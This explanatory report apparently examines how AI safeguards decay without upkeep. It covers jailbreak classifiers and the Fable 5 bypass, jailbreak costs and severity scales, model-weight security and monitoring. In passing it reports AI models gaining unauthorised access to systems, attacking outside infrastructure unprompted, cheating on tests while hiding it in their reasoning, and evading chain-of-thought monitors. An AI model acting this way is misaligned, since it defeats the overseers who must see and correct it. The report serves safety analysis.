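A developer's test results may not show the decline. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* points out that the usual benchmarks for classifiers are largely fixed, so a classifier can keep a good score while failing against newer jailbreaks.

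Classifiers can also fail without any new attack. Some take as input an embedding, a list of numbers that another model produces to represent a text. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that small updates to the embedding model can break such a classifier without warning, and recommends retraining the classifier after every update. Anthropic's probe uses the internal activity of the model it protects, so it probably needs similar upkeep.

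### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a precaution it calls a safety margin. In the month before the release, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on this problem.

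Researchers at Amazon found a way past the classifiers. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report, and on June 12, three days after the release, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that a US official had confirmed the order, and CNAS describes it as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

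Over the following two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. The classifier stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

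The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle the next one. The patch made Fable 5 less useful, because the new classifier blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When this happened, the service notified users and sent the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

In August, Anthropic loosened a different classifier, for biology. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests suggested that the model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. Staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail. Anthropic reported on August 7 that, in its tests, the retrained version cut biology "fallbacks", in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to people asking about symptoms, lab results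 or schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

The August change suggests that a developer can, with enough work, recover much of the usefulness lost to a cautious classifier. However, the change was unrelated to Amazon's jailbreak, and Anthropic did not report a similar reduction for coding. Loosening a classifier also carries risk, because attackers can try to imitate any request it newly allows.

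### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak justified the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes the technique as narrow and the vulnerabilities it uncovered as minor and already known. The company later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic argued that recalling models over findings like this would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

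The government gave less detail in public. CNAS reports that officials attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model. It also mentions reports that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had broken the safeguards. When CNAS published its account on June 26, it considered the jailbreak's severity still contested.

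Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, although the company had a strong interest in that conclusion. The comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so the same technique might still have drawn out abilities that only Fable 5 had if attackers had used it on harder targets.

Part of the difficulty was that the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, on which it is working with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has four criteria:

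- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a level between CJS-0 (informational) and CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria. The Amazon technique would probably get CJS-0 if Anthropic is right about it.

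CNAS proposes a similar set: universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the released content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak). Depth, which has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task the model carries out as an agent. It seems worth including because an attacker can do more with an agent that keeps working than with one forbidden answer.

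On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak can become less severe without any patch. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The score also depends on what people can already get from other AI models. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 may get a lower score even though Fable 5 is no better protected.

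### Hours to a universal jailbreak

UK AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares tests for biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. The experts took 10 minutes on the first system, where a publicly known attack was enough, and over seven hours on the second, which required a new one.

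The UK government's press release on these findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents the 40-fold figure as an improvement between model generations. The evidence is narrower, covering two systems and one heavily defended subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of UK AISI's red team, Davies gives less favourable comparisons. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

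Models' resistance to jailbreaks improved mainly because companies invested in classifiers and safety training. UK AISI found that general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack among models in a public attack competition. A more capable model is therefore unlikely to resist jailbreaks much better unless its developer does more work on its safeguards.

CNAS reports that UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours when they tested it in April 2026. It also reports that they developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. CNAS does not call this jailbreak universal, so its account is compatible with Anthropic's June 30 statement that nobody had found a universal one.

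These times don't continue the 40-fold trend, but defences may still have improved, because attackers had better tools in 2026. A system that took six hours to jailbreak that year may have been considerably stronger than one that took seven in 2025. The tests also mostly measure new systems with current safeguards, so they are evidence about K(t), the effort an attack takes while upkeep continues. Estimating C(t) would require leaving the seven-hour system unpatched for a year and then timing the attack again.

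### The cost of a jailbreak

FAR.AI measured cost in dollars. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of their building blocks, plus 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer, on flagship models from four companies. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these domains.

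| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert choice | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound that depends partly on the size of the test. Even after 1,000 failed attacks, up to about three in 1,000 could still work. All the cost estimates are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software. The test also left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers and tend to work better against strong defences.

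In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested adaptive attacks on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks without human help, and a jailbreak counted only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful. Fixed disguises for harmful requests worked in fewer than 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts on each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded on 8.5% of 7,826 harmful requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1.

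The models differed more on a one-shot attack based on persuasion, which worked on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.6% of requests to the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the gap. But real attackers can also switch to newer models, so defenders can't dismiss the result for that reason.

These findings are compatible with FAR.AI's result of zero for Fable 5. Franco's requests covered ten broad categories, including hate speech and copyright, while the strongest classifiers usually cover only a few high-risk subjects. Franco also counted individual harmful answers, which are easier to get than a jailbreak that works across a whole domain.

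### Do patches add up?

The main evidence that patches accumulate comes from the best-defended models. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of repeated work on layered defences. The previous models from the same companies, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every attack in the test. Franco's results for fixed disguises suggest that old techniques stay blocked. A developer that learns from a jailbreak can reuse the training examples and the improved design in its next model, and other companies can copy the methods it publishes. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defences against such misuse but has grown more hopeful, according to the Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

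The opposing view is that patching never produces a safeguard that can be left alone. A classifier learns the boundary between harmful and harmless requests from examples. CNAS argues that no such boundary is exact, so attackers will always be able to find gaps. Davies reports that UK AISI's team had broken every model it tried, and that attackers developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. Anthropic also expects someone to eventually find universal jailbreaks, and does not believe any company can currently make a model perfectly resistant.

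Progress in one domain doesn't necessarily spread to others. FAR.AI's expert-chosen attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

False alarms limit how many patches a developer can add. If each patch made a classifier refuse another 0.05% of ordinary requests, twenty patches would add one percentage point, or 100,000 refusals a day for a service with 10 million daily requests. Redesigning the classifier can reduce false alarms. Anthropic's first published classifiers refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, while the version with a probe refused 0.05% and was also harder to break. But Anthropic still accepted more false alarms when it needed stronger protection quickly, as it did with Fable 5's wide safety margin and July patch.

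The evidence that defences improve over time comes only from companies that kept working on them. Better classifiers and larger collections of known attacks make each new round of defence stronger, but staff have to carry them over to new models and keep adding to them. No result here shows that a classifier would stay effective for long without maintenance, and that is less likely now that automated search can find jailbreaks, which used to take an expert.

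Patching can still be worthwhile even if new jailbreaks keep appearing, because a safeguard only has to be too expensive for the relevant attacker to defeat. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' example had just under $30,000. FAR.AI's lower bound is about half that amount and applies only to attacks that don't adapt. Needing seven hours of expert work would stop many casual users, but that is a small part of any serious attempt to build a weapon. Once somebody shares the jailbreak, other attackers can skip that work, so the protection then depends on how quickly the developer notices and releases a fix.

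## Keeping model weights from being stolen

A developer can patch a served model because it controls every copy of the weights. Weight security protects that control from outside hackers and from employees who might copy the weights or help others do so. Like a classifier, it works only while people maintain it. Although a developer can repair a classifier after it fails, it has no way to recover stolen weights.

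### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research institute RAND (2024), explains why thieves would want a model's weights. Training a leading model takes vast amounts of computing, data and expertise, and the weights are the product of all three. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the model, a thief who has the weights needs only its architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief might infer from the weights, and the computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

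A thief can run a stolen model on their own computers, where the developer's classifiers, account bans and monitoring don't apply. They can also train away its refusals, as with any open-weight model. Filtering the training data would still have some effect, because it limits what the model learned in the first place.

Model weights are easier to protect because they take up terabytes, which makes copying them slow and fairly easy to notice. Most people who work with a model also need only its answers, so a company can let them use it through an interface that doesn't expose the weights.

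### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and national security officials. It sorted attackers into five categories by ability and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets, and SL3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop the ordinary operations of leading state hacking agencies, and SL5 should stop those agencies' top-priority operations.

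RAND also listed 38 ways to gain access to the weights, in nine categories. It included a method if there was evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases. The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each category of attacker.

A security level specifies an attack budget B but no horizon, meaning how long the protection will last. Attackers at the top level may work for years, but this is time spent on the attack, just as the 15 minutes in a TL-15 safe rating are time a burglar spends working on the safe. A company could reach SL3 and drop below it two years later without changing anything, if crime syndicates acquired better tools in the meantime.

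### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, government and data centres, is turning the top level, SL5, into detailed requirements. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is the first revision of these requirements. The attacker it considers is equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the operation and have up to $1 billion.

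This revision focuses on requirements that take years to prepare. A company can't quickly construct a shielded building or set up a staff vetting programme. Chip makers have to design security features into a chip before manufacturing it, so a company that asks for them later has to wait for the next generation. Thiergart and colleagues leave most routine controls to existing government standards, which later revisions will incorporate.

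Under the standard, the network for developing and running the most sensitive models has no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves". Each enclave is at a single site and runs only code that staff have tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave.

### What changes slowly and what staff must repeat

Most of the slow-changing controls also create recurring work:

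| Control | What changes slowly | What staff must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | No connection to outside networks | Screening the data and code that come in |
| Secure building | Unbroken walls, radio shielding, double-door entrances | Answering alarms within 5 to 15 minutes, escorting visitors |
| AI chips | Memory that the host computer can't read, checks on start-up software | Inspecting chips for tampering, signing approved code |
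| Limit on outgoing data | A hardware cap on transfer speed | Testing whether data can get out, adjusting the cap |
| Encrypted links between sites | Devices from two suppliers, one after the other | Replacing the encryption if someone breaks it |

Other controls consist almost entirely of repeated work. Under the standard, companies rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest of five clearance tiers and every 13 months at the highest, and review access agreements every year. They also have to install software fixes, watch for intruders and withdraw access from people who change jobs. An unpatched server gets easier to break into whenever someone publishes a new flaw, much as an unpatched classifier gets easier to bypass when someone publishes a jailbreak.

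An isolated enclave contains as little software as possible, so staff have less to patch. But every fix has to be tested and signed before it enters, so a known flaw may stay unpatched for longer.

The cap on outgoing data comes closest to working without upkeep. Thiergart and colleagues intend it to prevent theft "even if other security measures fail". If the weights take up S bytes and the cap is r bytes per second, sending them out through the network takes at least

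T = S / r

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 10,000 bytes per second. Sending them out would take about 6.3 years. If the thief compresses them to a quarter of their size, that falls to 1.6 years. If the company then raises the cap tenfold because its researchers need more output from the model, it falls to about two months. At that point most of the protection is gone, even though the hardware works as well as it did on the first day.

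Thiergart and colleagues accept that the cap works only while the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and they leave open how low to set it. The cap also doesn't stop somebody from walking out with a disk. Under the standard, companies use encrypted disks for transfers too large for the cap, so people will regularly handle them.

Encryption normally changes slowly, but it can need replacing quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic discovered weaknesses in current cryptography during testing, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026). Their own systems' move to new encryption had been several years away, but in early December 2026 they brought it forward to the first half of 2027. B.T.'s *AI-giganter sætter fart på sikkerhedstiltag for at beskytte data* (2026) adds that critical systems will move sooner and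 that the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A spy could likewise intercept encrypted model weights and read them years later if the encryption is broken. Replacing the encryption in the meantime wouldn't protect the copy the spy already has.

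### Do the slow controls hold by themselves?

If the security staff of an SL5 site left and the computers kept running, the walls, the shielding and the cap would still work. But walls work by delaying intruders, which is of limited use if no guard is coming. An intruder who set off an alarm would have all night instead of five minutes, and nobody would cancel the pass of an employee who resigned in anger.

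The slow-changing controls probably don't hold for long on their own against an attacker with a state's resources. But they slow the decay, and they reduce upkeep by leaving fewer connections to watch, fewer programs to patch and fewer people to vet. Thiergart (2025) makes a similar point about AI models that might try to escape in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres. Thiergart argues that no containment would hold a superintelligent model indefinitely, but that strong containment could give people time to find better solutions.

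Deleting a model is the exception to the need for upkeep, because once a company destroys every copy of a model it no longer uses, nobody has to guard the weights. Kletz's rule about chemical plants, that what you don't have can't leak, applies here almost literally. Deletion doesn't help with models still in use, which are usually the ones most worth stealing.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

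Because one theft is permanent, the chance of theft has to stay low in every year of the horizon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good upkeep holds it at 3% a year. The chance of at least one theft in H years is

1 − (1 − 0.03)^H

In another scenario, the company keeps its security the same while attackers gain stronger AI tools, and the yearly chance of a theft grows by half each year. The total chance of a theft is then 1 minus the product of the chances of getting through each year without one (0.97 × 0.955 × …).

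| Year | Constant: chance that year | Constant: total so far | Rising: chance that year | Rising: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 3% | 5.9% | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 3% | 8.7% | 6.8% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 3% | 11.5% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| 5 | 3% | 14.1% | 15.2% | 34.2% |

Even if the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of theft over five years would be about one in seven. To keep that chance below 5%, the company would have to hold the yearly risk to about 1%.

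A single bad year also does lasting damage. If the chance of theft is 3% a year but rises to 20% in the third year, perhaps because the company cut its security team, the chance of a theft over five years is 29%. Rehiring the team brings the chance back to 3% in later years, but it can't undo a theft that has already happened.

The same arithmetic gives a rough value for a slow-changing control. If isolating the network cuts every yearly chance in the rising case to a third, the first year's chance is 1% and the five-year total is 12.6%, slightly lower than with constant upkeep and no isolation. After six years the total is 19.2%, compared with 16.7% for constant upkeep. In this example, isolation makes up for about five years without upkeep.

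It is reasonable to assume that attackers improve. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers who use AI to work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. In August, more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of a "limited window" to prepare for such attacks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). But defenders can use the same tools to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, and there is no good public estimate of how fast the yearly chance of theft is rising, or whether it is rising at all at a well-defended company.

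### The level companies have reached

In May 2025, Thiergart personally estimated that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3, that a few perhaps had some SL4 measures, and that others were much further behind.

OpenAI and Anthropic now seem to have about the same level of security. Faisal cites a December 2026 Financial Times article in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. That should be enough to stop criminals but not a skilled government team. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Reuters could not verify the article.

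Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, which is a fair reason to doubt the exact level. But in its own risk report in August, Anthropic had said its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. It added that no leading developer meets the standard of protecting against such attackers.

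*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that reaching higher levels of security would require the companies to isolate their systems, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see, all of which could slow the development of new models. Companies racing each other therefore have a reason to put this off. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require them to do more.

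Money may not be enough either. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out spies without the government's help. They also ask whether certification means much when, as in their draft, the company's own security chief certifies the building. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies have started hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spying. These hires bring scarce expertise, but the company loses it if they leave.

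### Thefts and break-ins on record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed thefts of model weights, but RAND counts one leak of a leading model, or arguably two: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both companies had already shared the weights with selected outsiders, so the leaks were closer to breaches of trust than to break-ins, but the leaked copies were as impossible to recall as stolen ones.

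Public accounts of more recent incidents describe unauthorised access but no stolen weights. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employee accounts, and concludes that a state could easily steal the companies' secrets. The break-in is good evidence that OpenAI's outer defences were weak, but weaker evidence that its weights could be stolen, since they may have had further protection. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure in the same month without human direction. An attacker may therefore need fewer skilled people than RAND assumed in 2024.

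Rivals can also get much of a model's value without stealing its weights. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Others may steal the techniques behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) considers these harder to protect than weights, because they exist in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a conversation. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

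The lack of confirmed weight thefts is only mildly reassuring. A company may not notice a theft, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place, or it may prefer not to disclose one. A spy agency that stole weights would also have strong reasons to keep quiet. The record is also short. If five companies have each gone three years without a confirmed theft, that is 15 company-years. Even if the true risk were 18% per company per year, a run like that would happen about one time in twenty, assuming every theft becomes public. Such a record is too short to distinguish a yearly risk of 3% per company from one of 15%.

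## Monitoring use and behaviour

Monitoring protects only while people or programs keep watching and responding to what they find. If it lapses, a company can restart it, whereas a company can't recover stolen weights.

### Watching and responding

A barrier stops a harmful request without anyone having to notice it, while a monitor produces a report that has no effect until someone acts on it. The same classifier can be a barrier when it checks an answer before the user sees it, and part of a monitor when it searches past conversations. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies respond to what they detect by changing or blocking an answer, ending the session, asking for human review or, in severe cases, contacting the police.

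The chance that monitoring stops a case of misuse is the product of four chances:

P = r × f × v × a

Here r is the chance that the relevant records exist, f that the monitor flags them, v that a reviewer recognises the flagged case as real, and a that someone responds in time. With invented values of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, P is about 0.62. If reviewers become careless and v falls to 0.4, P halves to 0.31, even though the software works as well as before.

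P also affects the attacker's cost, C(t). An attacker who has to start again after each detection needs 1/(1 − P) attempts on average to succeed. If each attempt costs $1,000, success costs about $2,600 at P = 0.62 and $1,400 at P = 0.31. It costs $100,000 at P = 0.99 and $50,000 at P = 0.98, so a small drop in P reduces the attacker's cost most when monitoring catches nearly every attempt.

After a monitor is restarted, people can find what it missed only if someone kept the records and goes back to search them. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems without permission. Anthropic later explained that its search, which AI agents carried out, had overlooked a set of test transcripts. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group, and found a fourth incident that had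 gone unnoticed since January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

### When requests change

A company trains a monitor on examples of misuse and sets a threshold for raising an alarm. Both the examples and the threshold can become outdated even if the monitor doesn't change. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 10,000. The company then launches a tool for security engineers, whose ordinary work looks more suspicious, and the false alarm rate rises to 0.3%. Reviewers then get 30,000 false alarms a day. If they raise the threshold to reduce the load, the monitor will miss more real misuse.

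Misuse changes too. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A monitor trained on single chatbot conversations would have processed only fragments of this operation, each possibly harmless.

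The case is good evidence that monitors need new examples, but it doesn't show how fast an old monitor's accuracy falls. The Frontier Model Forum warns that probes, the simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, may perform poorly on the more varied cases found in real use, but it doesn't give a rate of decline either. It also notes that developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version of the model.

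### Reviewers and false alarms

Most alarms are false when misuse is rare, even if the monitor is accurate. Suppose 10 of a million daily conversations are harmful, and the monitor catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers get about 1,009 alarms, of which nine are real, so a reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 99% of the time.

People watching for rare signals become less attentive over time. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have studied it since the 1940s. Alarm fatigue is the related tendency to stop responding after many false alarms. Unlike a blip on a radar screen, a flagged conversation at an AI company stays in a queue until a reviewer opens it. A brief lapse of attention may therefore do little harm, but a growing backlog or a habit of quickly dismissing flags could do a lot.

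Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, review experiments in which people often accepted incorrect recommendations from AI systems, and explanations did not reliably make them more careful. Kasneci and Kasneci call the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should "calibration debt". Repeated good experiences increase reliance, and severe failures may be too rare to correct it. They add that a company can keep a human reviewer on paper while giving that person too little time, evidence or authority to disagree with the system.

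Their article is a perspective with no new measurements, and most of the experiments concern people taking advice from AI, not safety staff checking alarms. The effect probably runs in the same direction for safety staff, because a reviewer who sees a summary and a risk score is also taking advice from a machine. Its size could be quite different for trained staff who know that some alarms are real.

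### Losing the data

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same prompt hundreds of times, expecting one version to get through. A monitor can't connect the attempts if the company deletes each one after answering it.

Many business customers had agreements that Anthropic would keep none of their data. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, it required these customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Only a small group of approved reviewers could read a conversation, normally after it was flagged for serious harm, and the system logged every access. Cloud companies enforced the rule. AWS's *Data retention* explains that Amazon's Bedrock service blocks a request if the model requires data retention and the customer's account keeps no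 data.

The requirement for these customers lasted less than three months. On September 1, Anthropic announced a replacement and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without retention until it was ready (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to customer objections and notes that OpenAI had already adopted zero retention. The replacement reached public beta in late November, so for about twelve weeks Anthropic's safeguards could check requests only one at a time for customers who took the offer. If someone spread an attack over many of those requests, Anthropic has no records in which to find it.

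Under the new system, customers store the conversations in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software, or the cloud provider's, analyses a rolling window of this traffic and sends any warnings to the customer. No Anthropic employee needs to review them. This restores the records, but it leaves most of the reviewing and responding to the customer. A bank's security team, for example, knows its own staff and is well placed to spot a stolen password, but it will see far fewer real cases than a central team would, which makes it harder to stay practised. An organisation that deliberately misused the model would receive the warnings about itself. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible organisations, which presumably reduces that risk.

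The privacy terms also affect upkeep. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not train classifiers on the stored data, so it can't directly improve the monitor using new kinds of misuse found there.

### Written reasoning that reveals less

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, can show a monitor that a model plans to cheat on a task before it does so. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described monitoring this text as a useful but imperfect safeguard that might be fragile. The safeguard can weaken even if nobody attacks it, because developers can make the reasoning less informative while improving the model in other ways.

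In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues proposed two measures. Legibility is whether a person can follow the model's reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. The leading models they tested scored high on both.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which companies do to save computing. Another model rated the coverage and legibility of its reasoning, each from 0 to 4, and the researchers combined the two ratings as √(coverage × legibility). They then applied a repair and measured how much of the drop in this score it reversed.

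| Test questions | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 | 56.3% |
| General knowledge | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 | 42.4% |
| Maths | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 | 23.6% |

These losses are modest, and the reasoning stayed mostly readable. But they came from only 200 training steps with no intention of hiding anything, and the scores were still falling when training ended.

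The repair rewards reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict. For a request x, reasoning z and output o, the reward is

(log p(o | x, z) − log of the average p(o | x, z′)) / length of o

The average covers every piece of reasoning z′ the model wrote for the same request. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.4 on average, the reward is positive. A penalty discourages the model from changing what follows a given piece of reasoning, because it could otherwise invent a private code.

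Anwar and colleagues also tried the repair on a smaller model they had trained to cheat on programming tests and hide it. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating before the repair and 37.4% afterwards, a large improvement that still left most of the cheating undetected. False alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%.

Concealment of this kind can arise when developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good. *CoT Monitoring* (2025), an OpenAI paper, found that too much of this reward taught models to hide their intent while continuing to cheat. Companies therefore try to keep the reasoning out of the scores used in training, but they have made mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to this scoring.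 The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed similar mistakes in several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but explains how the tests could have missed a loss. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of the affected training runs, and the grader marked down only those, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its average monitorability score stayed the same.

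Ordinary progress may matter more than these accidents. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning leaves the monitor less to read. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models do more of this unwritten work as pretraining improves. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports the same pattern and adds that some architecture changes have a similar effect. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability, a model's ability to shape its written reasoning on purpose. It calls these measures imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent.

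Controllability seems to have changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their reasoning even when told that someone was monitoring it. By September, according to the news site Forkast, the controllability score had risen from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that monitorability had decreased substantially between the two models. OpenAI says the findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitor, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. The results therefore show that Astra could evade monitoring, but they are much weaker evidence that it does so in normal use.

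*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that reasoning can also become more informative early in reinforcement learning, depending on the training data. Some apparent losses in monitorability are measurement errors. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a test of whether a monitor could catch a model deliberately underperforming. The score had seemed to drop late in training, but by then the model had nearly stopped underperforming, so the test was mostly picking up chance errors.

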